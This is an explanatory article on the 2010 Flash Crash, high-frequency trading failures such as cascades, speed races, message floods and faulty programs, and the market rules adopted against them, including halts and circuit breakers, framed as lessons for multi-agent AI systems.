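# Market rules adopted to restrain high-frequency trading programs, and what they suggest for AI agents

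## How electronic markets work and how trading programs can fail together

In high-frequency trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other financial assets, reacting within thousandths or even millionths of a second and seldom holding a position for long. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, in what soon became known as the Flash Crash. Regulators and exchanges responded with many new rules over the following years. Some stop trading after a sharp fall or keep prices inside moving limits. Others require firms to keep quoting prices, check orders before sending them, register their programs or pay for excess messages. A few exchanges have also deliberately slowed their own systems.

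The programs belonged to rival firms, and most of them worked as designed. The trouble was a collective failure, which is a bad outcome for a whole market or system that arises even though each program does what its owner wants. AI agents that act for different owners may cause collective failures outside finance, so the record of the market rules is relevant there too.

### The order book

An order book is the list of offers to buy and sell waiting on an exchange, arranged by price. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Depth is the quantity waiting to be bought or sold at and near those two prices. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks, and quantities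 come in fixed units called lots.

Gould and colleagues use the example of a small order book with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. Buyers are waiting for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and several at $1.48. The table gives the best prices after each of four possible orders, starting from this same book each time.

| Arriving order | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting book) | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 |
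| Buy 3 lots, paying at most $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.53 | $0.02 |
| Buy 3 lots at once | $1.50 | $1.54 | $0.04 |
| Sell 4 lots at once | $1.48 | $1.53 | $0.05 |
| Sell 4 lots, accepting no less than $1.50 | $1.49 | $1.50 | $0.01 |

The order to buy at $1.51 is a limit order. No seller will accept that price yet, so the order waits in the book and becomes the new bid. The buyer may get a better price than by buying immediately, but the order may never trade. The order to buy at once is a market order. It trades immediately, using up the offers to sell at $1.53 and raising the ask by a cent.

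The sale of four lots is larger than the quantity bid for at the best price, so the exchange fills it from the highest bid down: two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48. The seller receives an average of $1.4925 a lot, and the bid drops by two cents although nobody has learned anything new about the asset. If the seller had set a minimum price of $1.50, two lots would have sold, the other two would have waited, and the bid would have dropped by only one cent. A selling program's effect on the price therefore depends on its instructions as well as the size of the sale.

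Real order books can be nearly as thin at the best prices. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) reproduces one for Microsoft shares with an ask of $24.069. An order to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08, worth about $48,000, would take all 1,700 shares offered within that limit, leave 300 unfilled and raise the ask to $24.09.

### Market makers and high-frequency trading firms

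Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so a market maker offers to trade with either. It quotes both a buying and a selling price, and earns the difference. In the book above, a firm that buys at $1.50 and sells at $1.53 makes three cents a unit. Gould and colleagues note that the firm also takes two risks. It may end up holding an asset it does not want, and it may be trading with somebody who knows more about the asset's value. Many exchanges also pay a small rebate for each waiting order that trades, funded by a fee on the incoming order.

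High-frequency trading (HFT) firms have taken over much of this work. They trade for their own account at very high speed and volume and hold positions briefly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described them in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a few months before the Flash Crash. It mentioned servers placed next to the exchange's computers, direct data feeds, large numbers of orders cancelled almost at once, and almost no positions held overnight. It also warned that the term had no clear definition. Market making is only one HFT strategy. Another is arbitrage, in which a firm buys, say, a fund that tracks a basket of shares and sells the shares when the two prices drift apart.

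A few firms can do much of the trading in a market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares. More than 15,000 accounts traded it during the four days they examined. In the three days before the crash, about 15 HFT accounts made up 34% of the volume, and about 189 slower market makers made up another 10%.

On the old trading floors, exchanges gave their official market makers, the specialists, advantages in when and where they could trade. In return, specialists had to quote steadily and avoid trades that would unsettle the price. An electronic exchange lets anybody post limit orders, so it has no such advantages to offer in exchange for these duties. The SEC observed that HFT firms had no significant duties towards the quality of the market. They also usually lacked regular customers, whose future business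 might press a dealer to keep quoting in bad conditions. The E-mini market imposed no quoting duties on anyone. Some exchanges still sign up market makers with formal obligations, but a firm that quotes without signing up can cancel all its orders and wait until the market calms.

### Four kinds of collective failure

A cascade begins when selling is heavy and the intermediaries who would normally buy withdraw. A large sale uses up the buy orders at several price levels, as in the worked example. The lower price triggers stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level, and these sales use up more buy orders. Market makers who bought on the way down now hold more than they want, so they lower their bids or cancel them. The next sale then moves the price further than the last one did, even though it is no bigger.

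No single firm has reason to prevent this. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a model by Huang and Wang in which staying in the market all the time costs money. Each market maker therefore keeps only the capacity that pays for itself in ordinary trading, which is too little for a rare, very large sale. Larger reserves would help everybody when such a sale came, but the firm holding them would bear the cost every day. The E-mini data fit the model. HFT accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts and slower market makers never more than 1,500, while the selling program at the centre of the crash was set to sell 75,000.

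Traders may also stop quoting when they have plenty to trade with. *Liquidity Effects of Trading Frequency* (Gayduk and Nadtochiy, 2015) models how this can happen. A trader has to place a limit order before seeing the demand that will meet it, so the order may be filled just as the price turns against the trader. When trading is frequent and everyone expects the price to stay level on average, spreads in the model are narrow and the market is efficient. But if trading is frequent enough, even a very slight expectation of a rise or fall can make it best for traders to withdraw or to quote far from the going price. The result is mathematical and assumes an idealised exchange with infinitely many tiny traders. It establishes that traders can withdraw without any shortage of supply or demand, but not how often they do.

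The survey *What do we know about high frequency trading* points out that similar cascades occurred in manual markets, even where market makers had a duty to quote. This is a reason to doubt that quoting duties would be enough by themselves.

Trading firms race each other every day, and the cost is hard to see because these races don't produce a dramatic event like a crash. When public news changes the value of an asset, a market maker's quote is out of date until the firm cancels it. If a rival's order arrives before the cancellation, the rival can trade at the old price, which is called latency arbitrage or sniping. Only the first to arrive profits, so firms spend money on speed.

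Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms compete for $10 million a year of such profits, and that faster equipment costs $3 million a year. If they are equally fast, each takes $5 million. If only one upgrades, it takes all $10 million and nets $7 million. The other then does better to upgrade too, because it nets $2 million instead of nothing, and both end up $3 million a year worse off than when they started. If both promised not to upgrade, the promise would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

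The UK government's *Minimum resting times and transaction order ratios* argues that a firm gains from being faster than its rivals, while the quality of the market depends on the absolute speed of trading. It also makes the stronger and more disputed claim that markets long ago passed the speed at which faster trading helps anyone. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021) extrapolates from UK data to estimate that the race for speed is worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

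In a flood, firms send so many messages that the cost of handling them falls on others. A market maker has to revise its quotes whenever prices move, and the SEC noted in 2010 that this could mean cancelling 90% or more of its orders, often within a second. Each extra message costs its sender almost nothing, but the exchange, the data feed operators and everyone who receives the data must have the capacity to process it.

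The heaviest message traffic today is in US options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. A single share can have hundreds of them, and a move in the share price can change the value of them all. According to staff figures in the SEC's *Roundtable on Options Market Structure* (2026), the number of different options traded in a year rose from about 594,000 in 2012 to nearly 4.9 million in 2025. The median daily count of messages rose from about 9 billion in January 2017 to 131 billion in December 2025. By March 2025 the options feed carried 17,398 quotes for every trade. For shares, the ratio fell from 17 in 2017 to 13 at the end of 2025. Much of the options traffic probably comes from the number of contracts that need a new quote after each price move. Speed alone does not explain it, because fast programs trade both shares and options.

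Market data subscribers pay for the bandwidth to receive messages that others send. The Options Price Reporting Authority (OPRA) distributes the combined quotes of all the options exchanges. In a notice to subscribers, OPRA (2025) projected 311 billion messages a day from July 2026. Subscribers who also take the backup stream need double the bandwidth.

Some floods of messages look more deliberate. *Quote Stuffing* (2017) examines bursts of orders and cancellations on the Nasdaq exchange, which averaged 917 episodes a day at their peak in 2011. During these bursts, spreads widened and volatility rose, including on other exchanges, and the public feed that combines prices from all exchanges slowed down. The market share of HFT firms rose, as one would expect if firms with direct data feeds profit while everyone else waits for the public feed. However, this pattern does not prove that anyone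 sent the messages for that purpose.

A single faulty program fits the definition of collective failure less neatly, because it does not do what its owner wants. The damage becomes collective when other programs respond to its mistaken orders as they would to any others. They trade against those orders or follow the prices they set, which spreads the error to people with no connection to the firm that made it. The standard example is Knight, a US trading firm whose software sent a stream of unintended orders in 2012.

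A firm has a strong motive to avoid such errors because it pays for its own bad trades. But it does not pay for the losses of strangers, and competitors may be running newer code while it tests. Firms left to themselves will therefore test less than would be best for the market as a whole. These errors differ from cascades in that switching off one program ends the original fault, whereas a cascade can happen without any program being broken. A faulty program can also start a cascade if it sells heavily enough.

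### Rules and remedies

The market rules are institutional remedies, meaning rules of the shared venue that bind every participant, whatever its aims. A dispositional remedy changes what an individual program or agent aims at or is inclined to do. For example, a firm could rewrite its own program to keep buying in a falling market, even at a loss.

Most of the rules mainly address one kind of failure, but registration is harder to classify. In 2014 SEC chair Mary Jo White announced a plan to make unregistered HFT firms register. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), her stated concern was destabilising strategies in vulnerable markets, which is closer to a cascade than to a software fault. Registration is in the last row here because its most direct use is to let an authority find out whose program acted.

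| Failure | Rules against it | How they are meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Trading halts, price bands, quoting obligations, larger tick sizes | Halts and bands give buyers time to return; quoting duties, and ticks that guarantee a wider spread, are meant to keep more bids in the book |
| Race | Speed bumps (short deliberate delays), batch auctions (orders collected and matched together at one price) | A tiny advantage in speed is worth less |
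| Flood | Order-to-trade ratios, fees on cancelled orders, minimum resting times | The sender pays for excess messages or has to send fewer |
| Faulty program | Pre-trade controls, kill switches, registration and testing of algorithms | The firm or exchange can block bad orders quickly, and the authority can trace them |

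## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the staffs of the CFTC and SEC published on 30 September 2010. The CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) regulates US futures markets. The report describes two shortages of buyers. The first was in the E-mini futures contract and ended soon after 2:45 p.m. Eastern time. The second began in individual shares at about that time and lasted until about 3:00. Kirilenko and colleagues mislabel the report's times as Central when they quote it; in their own data, the fall starts at 1:32 p.m. Central, which is 2:32 Eastern.

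### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Traders were nervous well before the crash. The European debt crisis was getting worse, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large US companies had fallen about 2.5%. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini order book had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The sale was larger than all the bids then in the book. The program targeted 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The regulators did not name the seller. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's executive summary and some press coverage, identifies it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. Barclays Capital had supplied the algorithm,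 but Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

The same firm had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. For that sale, it used manual trading and several algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the program on 6 May.

HFT firms and other intermediaries were probably the first buyers. The HFT firms built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44 while the program was still selling. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrage firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares, or units in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

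With few outside buyers left, the HFT firms traded rapidly with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The report calls this a "hot potato" effect. Bids in the E-mini book fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

The prices in the table come from the 2011 draft of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues.

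| Time (Eastern) | E-mini price, in index points | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The rapid fall begins |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 | Heavy selling meets a nearly empty book |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

The pause came from Stop Logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market. CME designed it to catch cascades of stop-loss orders. Before completing a trade, the system checks whether the trade would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. The next trade would have moved the price by 6.5 points, so the system stopped all trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during that time. The exchange then reopened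 with a single-price auction, as it does at the start of every trading day.

Prices were unsteady for a few more seconds, then began to climb. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the rest by about 2:51, while the price was rising quickly. The market could absorb the same program's sales without falling once buyers had returned.

### How a volume target speeds up selling

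A seller who follows a volume target assumes that a busy market can absorb more selling. This is reasonable when the volume comes from new buyers, but not when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

A simple model with invented figures shows how this can speed up a sale. Suppose that other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute among themselves. Each contract the program sells then changes hands *n* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, total volume is 20,000 + *ns*, and in the next minute the program sells 9% of that. If *n* stays the same and is below about 11, the program's sales settle at

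*s* = 1,800 / (1 − 0.09*n*).

The program sells faster when contracts change hands more often, even if no extra outside buyers arrive. If every contract stays with its first buyer, *n* is 1 and the program sells about 1,980 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, the program sells about 3,270 a minute, and at ten times it sells 18,000. At twelve times or more, it sells more each minute until it has nothing left.

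Nobody has published how often each contract changed hands on 6 May, so the model can't be used to measure how strong the effect was. However, the CFTC and SEC found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though longer-term buyers and arbitrage firms had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. They concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a sale. The program's 75,000 contracts were about 1.5% of the 5.1 million traded that day, but the bids in the order book could not cover them.

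A price limit would have broken the loop, because the program would have stopped selling once the price fell below the limit. But this remedy depends on every large seller choosing sensible settings, and a seller in a hurry may prefer a program that is certain to complete the sale.

### The collapse in individual shares

Many firms that quote prices for shares have systems that stop trading automatically after an unusually large price move. At about 2:45 p.m. many of these systems stopped trading, and people at each firm had to decide whether to resume.

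Trading firms told the regulators they had worried that the prices might be a data error, that they might be close to their limits on losses or holdings, and that their computers might not cope with the volume. They also worried that the exchanges might cancel some trades afterwards. If a firm had bought one share and sold another as a hedge, cancelling only one of those trades would leave it with an unwanted risk. Because so many prices had fallen together, some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about.

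Some firms responded by widening their spreads or offering smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Wholesale dealers usually fill many orders from small investors themselves, but many sent most of these orders to the exchanges, where the orders competed for the few bids left.

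Individual shares therefore kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many of the sales came from small investors' stop-loss orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about 2 billion shares, worth more than $56 billion. Over 98% of the shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60% away from that price. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, which market makers post far from the market price only to meet their duty to quote. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all the trades that were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

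Each firm had good reason to stop its own system, but sell orders kept arriving while those firms were not buying. CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, which an institutional remedy can do but a safeguard inside one firm cannot. Cancelling trades is also an institutional remedy. It spared investors some very large losses, but the firms had left the market partly because trades might be cancelled.

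### What the HFT firms did

Kirilenko and colleagues obtained records of every regular E-mini trade during stock market hours on 3–6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded actively but held little. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day could typically stray from that position by no more than 0.5% of volume. The 16 intermediaries with the most trades became the HFT group, and the rest became the market makers. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on 3–5 May and kept the same groups for 6 May, so the definition did not guarantee that the intermediaries would hold little during the crash.

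Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts. In the 13 minutes of the fall, longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts and longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. A third group, whose holdings varied more during the day, bought most of the difference. Many traders in this group were probably arbitrage firms, which could take on more futures because they were selling shares at the same time.

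The study then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second. On the three days before the crash, for each tick the price rose in a given second, the HFT accounts together bought about 32 contracts in that second and the market makers sold about 14. HFT firms therefore tended to trade in the direction of the price, while market makers traded against it. This matches the HFT firms' habit of taking the last contracts on offer just before the price changed, which the study interprets as a sign of sniping.

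The HFT firms' trading pattern did not change significantly during the crash, but the market makers' pattern did. Market makers normally bought in the same second as the price fell, and this response almost disappeared. However, they kept the contracts they had already bought until after the trading pause, while the HFT firms sold about 2,000 of theirs just before it. A firm can therefore add to the selling in a crash while trading as it usually does.

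The study could have missed a moderate change in HFT firms' behaviour, because the fall lasted only 13 minutes and, in the main regression, price changes and past holdings explain about 2% of the variation in HFT trading from one second to the next. The data also leave out orders that never traded, so they don't show whether HFT firms cancelled bids. The study isn't independent support for the official report, which relied partly on an early version of the same analysis.

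If the finding is right, a regulator who inspected these programs beforehand would probably have found nothing wrong with them, because passing contracts on within seconds is harmless when there are plenty of other buyers. A rule against this kind of failure therefore has to depend on market conditions.

A survey in June 2010 found that over 80% of US retail financial advisers thought overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading (HFT) was a main contributor to the volatility. In early slides, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote instead that HFT firms "did not cause the Flash Crash". They were more cautious in their 2011 draft, concluding that HFT firms did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse. They added that the firms' holdings were too small for the firms to have caused or prevented the fall without trading very differently.

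The article published in 2017 keeps the finding that HFT behaviour did not change, but no longer concludes that HFT firms made the crash worse. It says that their late selling coincided with further price falls, and that the regressions do not establish a cause. The drafts therefore support rules aimed specifically at HFT firms more strongly than the article does.

### Other explanations and the rules they suggest

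The day after the report appeared, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Several of the competing explanations can be true at once. The explanations matter for regulation because each makes a different rule look useful.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara emphasise order-flow toxicity, their term for the market maker's risk of trading with better-informed people. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and compares the trades started by buyers with those started by sellers. In a block of 50,000 contracts with 30,000 started by buyers and 20,000 by sellers, the imbalance is 10,000 out of 50,000, or 0.2. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent blocks. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, VPIN was abnormally high for hours before the crash.

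If this explanation is right, market makers had reason to leave before the big sale began. An exchange could watch the measure and, when it rises, slow trading or pay market makers to stay. But one crash can't show how often the measure is high on days without a crash. If it often is, the exchange would interrupt a lot of normal trading.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue from evidence they call suggestive that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrage lets a seller in one market indirectly reach buyers in all the others. Without it, only local buyers are left, and the sale becomes very expensive. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article on the study, share prices on different exchanges had stopped matching just before the crash. The shares in which arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash.

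This seems to contradict the official report, in which arbitrage firms spread the fall from futures to shares. But the firms could have linked the markets at first and then stopped when prices began to move too fast.

It is less clear how much working arbitrage would have helped at the lowest point. According to official figures, bids in SPY were equivalent to about 1,200 E-mini contracts, and bids in the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050. The selling program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. Even perfect arbitrage between these two markets would have added few buyers, although there were other buyers in the underlying shares. If broken arbitrage was the main cause, regulators should coordinate their rules across markets, because a safeguard in only one market may cut that market off from buyers elsewhere.

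Nanex, a market data company, disputes the official report's account of the seller, arguing that the selling program never sent orders that would trade immediately. Nanex says the orders waited in the book until buyers accepted them, so other traders must have used up the bids and pushed the price down. If so, a limit on large selling programs would miss the cause, and rules on the firms that sold aggressively would make more sense. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an earlier version of the Menkveld and Yueshen study, in which half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately. If that is correct, Nanex's claim is wrong as stated, but it may still be partly right, since the other half were limit orders and some may have waited for buyers.

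The last explanation is market manipulation. In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home in west London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply and demand. The authorities alleged that Sarao's large sell orders had contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

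Sarao's guilty plea established that he broke the law, but not whether he helped to cause the crash. A fake sell order uses up no bids, so it can lower the price only if other traders react by selling or withdrawing. The fund manager's program, by contrast, actually sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. Sarao also used these methods for several years without causing a similar crash. His orders may have added to the nervousness on 6 May, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause.

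The case supports a ban on spoofing. It also supports better tracing of orders, since the charges came five years after the crash. But neither measure would have stopped the programs that weren't spoofing from interacting as they did.

### The five-second pause as evidence for halts

The timing of the E-mini's recovery supports the case for trading halts. The contract reached its lowest price in the second when the pause began, and it reopened three ticks higher. The CFTC and SEC report that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. Figures in the 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues are consistent with this. In the 13 minutes of the fall, longer-term investors sold about 6,200 contracts a minute and bought about 3,800. In the next 23 minutes, they sold about 4,800 a minute and bought about the same number.

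The pause may have helped by giving new bids time to collect. Before it, each sale met only the few bids in the book at that moment. The reopening auction matched the collected bids with the waiting sell orders at one price, so the benefit may have come as much from the auction as from the pause itself.

But there was only one such pause that afternoon, and nobody can know what the E-mini would have done without it. Stop Logic acts only after a very sharp move, and by then the price may be low enough to attract buyers anyway. According to the 2011 draft, the rapid fall itself drew in longer-term buyers. If so, some recovery would have followed even without a pause, perhaps from a lower price.

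Comparing the E-mini with individual shares does not settle the question either. Shares had no pause that covered every exchange at once, and many kept falling, but the missing pause may not be the reason. Their market makers had also just watched the futures market collapse, and the shares traded on many exchanges instead of one.

Five seconds is hardly enough for an investor to study the news and decide to buy, so the new bids probably came mainly from programs and from traders already watching the price. The episode is good evidence that a very short stop followed by an auction can interrupt a cascade when willing buyers are already present. It is much weaker evidence for a halt of several minutes, which is meant to give people time to think.

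## Market-wide trading halts

A market-wide trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading in every share when a share index falls by a set amount. Unlike the safeguards inside individual firms on 6 May 2010, it stops sellers as well as buyers.

US exchanges adopted the first rule for market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The Brady report, the official inquiry into that crash, argued that a market without buyers halts anyway, in a disorderly way, so it is better to plan the halt in advance. A halt gives investors time to judge whether the news justifies the fall, and buyers who were not watching time to arrive. Firms and exchanges can also check whether a data error or a faulty program caused the price moves. The best length for a halt depends on whether the missing traders are people or programs, because people need longer to return.

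### The US rule, and why it did nothing on 6 May 2010

The current rule compares the S&P 500 index every second with the previous day's close. The table assumes a close of 5,000.

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

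The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. They stop trading in all shares and share options, and the futures exchange CME also stops trading in its share index contracts.

The exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error, as they describe in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The first triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, equal to 12% and 19% in 1988. As the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but on 27 October 1997 a fall of only 4.54% still set off the first halt, at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow lost another 200 points, and at 3:30 the second trigger closed the market for the day.

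The SEC's staff found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign of a shortage of buyers. The general view afterwards was that the second trigger may have added to the selling, because it was so close to the first and would end trading for the day.

In April 1998 the exchanges therefore raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%. These rules were in force during the Flash Crash but did not stop trading, because the Dow was down only about 9% at its worst. Even a slightly deeper fall would not have stopped trading, because the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the rapid fall began at 2:32. The SEC approved the present thresholds and the later cut-off in 2012. Had they applied in 2010, and assuming the S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow, they would have stopped trading before the fall ended. That might have been early enough to help many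 individual shares, which were still falling after 2:45.

### Why a pause might bring buyers back

The main theoretical argument for halts comes from a 1991 model by Greenwald and Stein. The economist Lucy Ackert summarises it in *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review for the UK Government Office for Science. The model depends on transactional risk, the uncertainty about the price at which an order will trade.

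Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $50 and sees it at $46. On a normal day, a market order to buy would trade close to $46. In a crash, the price on the screen may be out of date, and the order might trade at $42 or at $53. The investor waits, and so does everybody else who thinks the share is cheap. Without their orders, the price falls further, even though they all would have liked to buy. A limit order at $50 would prevent overpaying, but the investor could still buy just before a further fall.

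A halt followed by a single-price auction removes much of this uncertainty, because the exchange announces whether buy or sell interest is greater before any order trades. The argument assumes that the price has dropped below what the shares are worth and that willing buyers exist. If bad news fully justifies the fall, the halt only postpones it. Greenwald and Stein also modelled a single share, so applying their result to a whole market requires some extrapolation.

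### The magnet effect

The main objection to halts is that traders can anticipate them. Somebody who needs to sell today and fears being locked in will sell before the price reaches the trigger. Those early sales push the price towards the trigger, which is why economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam modelled it in 1994. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare downward price spirals in shares with bank runs. The comparison suggests how a halt rule could cause the kind of collective failure it is meant to prevent, since each seller gains by leaving first but all of them lose from the rush.

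*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that the effect can occur without panic. Its model has one share, which stands for the whole market and pays a single dividend at the end of the day. News about the dividend arrives continuously. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast the dividend is growing and do not learn from each other. One group judges the growth rate correctly. The other becomes too gloomy after bad news and too hopeful after good news, so after a run of bad news the first group is the more optimistic.

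Without a breaker, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. When there are hardly any bonds to hold instead of shares, the price *S* follows from

1/*S* = *w*/*S*ₒ + (1 − *w*)/*S*ₚ.

Here *S*ₒ is the price if everyone were an optimist, *S*ₚ is the price if everyone were a pessimist, and *w* is the fraction of all wealth that optimists own. If optimists value the share at 100, pessimists value it at 90, and optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is about 98.

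With a breaker added, the market closes for the rest of the day once the price drops to 90. An optimist who is in debt at the close cannot sell if more bad news arrives, and could lose everything. The investors in the model will not accept any risk of ruin, so the optimists refuse to borrow at the close. The pessimists then have nobody to lend to and must keep their own wealth in shares. They will do that only at a price that matches their valuation, however little of the total wealth they own. The breaker therefore trips as soon as the pessimists' valuation reaches 90, when the price would otherwise have been about 98.

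The optimists start repaying their debts before the halt, as the price nears the trigger, and this lowers the price further. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price both by reducing the expected dividend and by making a closure more likely. The breaker has little effect when the price is far from the trigger, but it pushes the price down more strongly as the trigger gets closer.

Oddly, the effect is stronger when there are few pessimists. If they owned half the wealth in the example, the price without a breaker would be about 95, so the breaker would make less difference. The model also suggests that regulators could set a threshold that looks safely distant in data from before the breaker existed but is too tight once traders know about it.

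The model leaves out the hidden information and coordination failures that might justify a halt, so it shows the harms better than the benefits. Its basic version also keeps the market closed until the end of the day. A 15-minute pause locks investors in for much less time and should pull the price less. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

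The four economists tested the predictions on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment and how trading changed as that distance shrank. Volatility rose faster the closer the market came to the threshold. Trading volume also increased, and returns became more negatively skewed, meaning that sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises.

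All of this fits the model, but bad news is usually still arriving when a market is already down 5%, and bad news raises volatility and volume with or without a breaker. There is also little data from near the threshold. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days between the start of the present system and early 2021, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. The most informative observations therefore probably come from a single crisis.

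Laboratory markets avoid this problem, because the experimenter can run the same market with and without a halt. The Government Office for Science review describes an experiment by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) with three versions: closure for the rest of the period, a temporary halt, and no interruption. Participants traded faster when a halt was near, as the magnet effect predicts, but prices strayed from their expected value by about as much in all three versions. A laboratory market has no indebted funds or worldwide news, so the experiment is better evidence that traders speed up before a halt than of how much damage this does.

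### China in January 2016

China adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after severe falls in 2015. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016, and the index hit both triggers that day, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday 7 January it hit both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The authorities suspended the breaker that day.

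The seven minutes are the most suggestive evidence for the magnet effect in any real market. Anyone still holding shares when trading resumed knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to news and contributed to higher volatility, and reports a magnet effect near the triggers. Individual investors dominate Chinese trading, according to the study. They may be quicker to rush to sell than professional firms, although the model by Chen and his co-authors produces the magnet effect without assuming panic.

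Even so, two days cannot show how far the index would have fallen without the rule. The market had already fallen sharply in 2015, when it had no circuit breaker.

### The United States in March 2020

As the coronavirus spread, the US market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) halted trading four times in ten days, each time at the threshold of a 7% fall from the previous day's close, according to the MWCB Working Group.

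| Date | Halt began (Eastern time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked. Trading in more than 9,000 stocks stopped promptly each time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. CME had to halt futures trading manually after a conference call, which took about a minute, and around 4,400 contracts traded during the four delays.

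The group, made up of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, also concluded that the halts calmed the market. Second-to-second price changes did become smaller after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, usually the most volatile part of the day, so volatility would probably have fallen somewhat without them.

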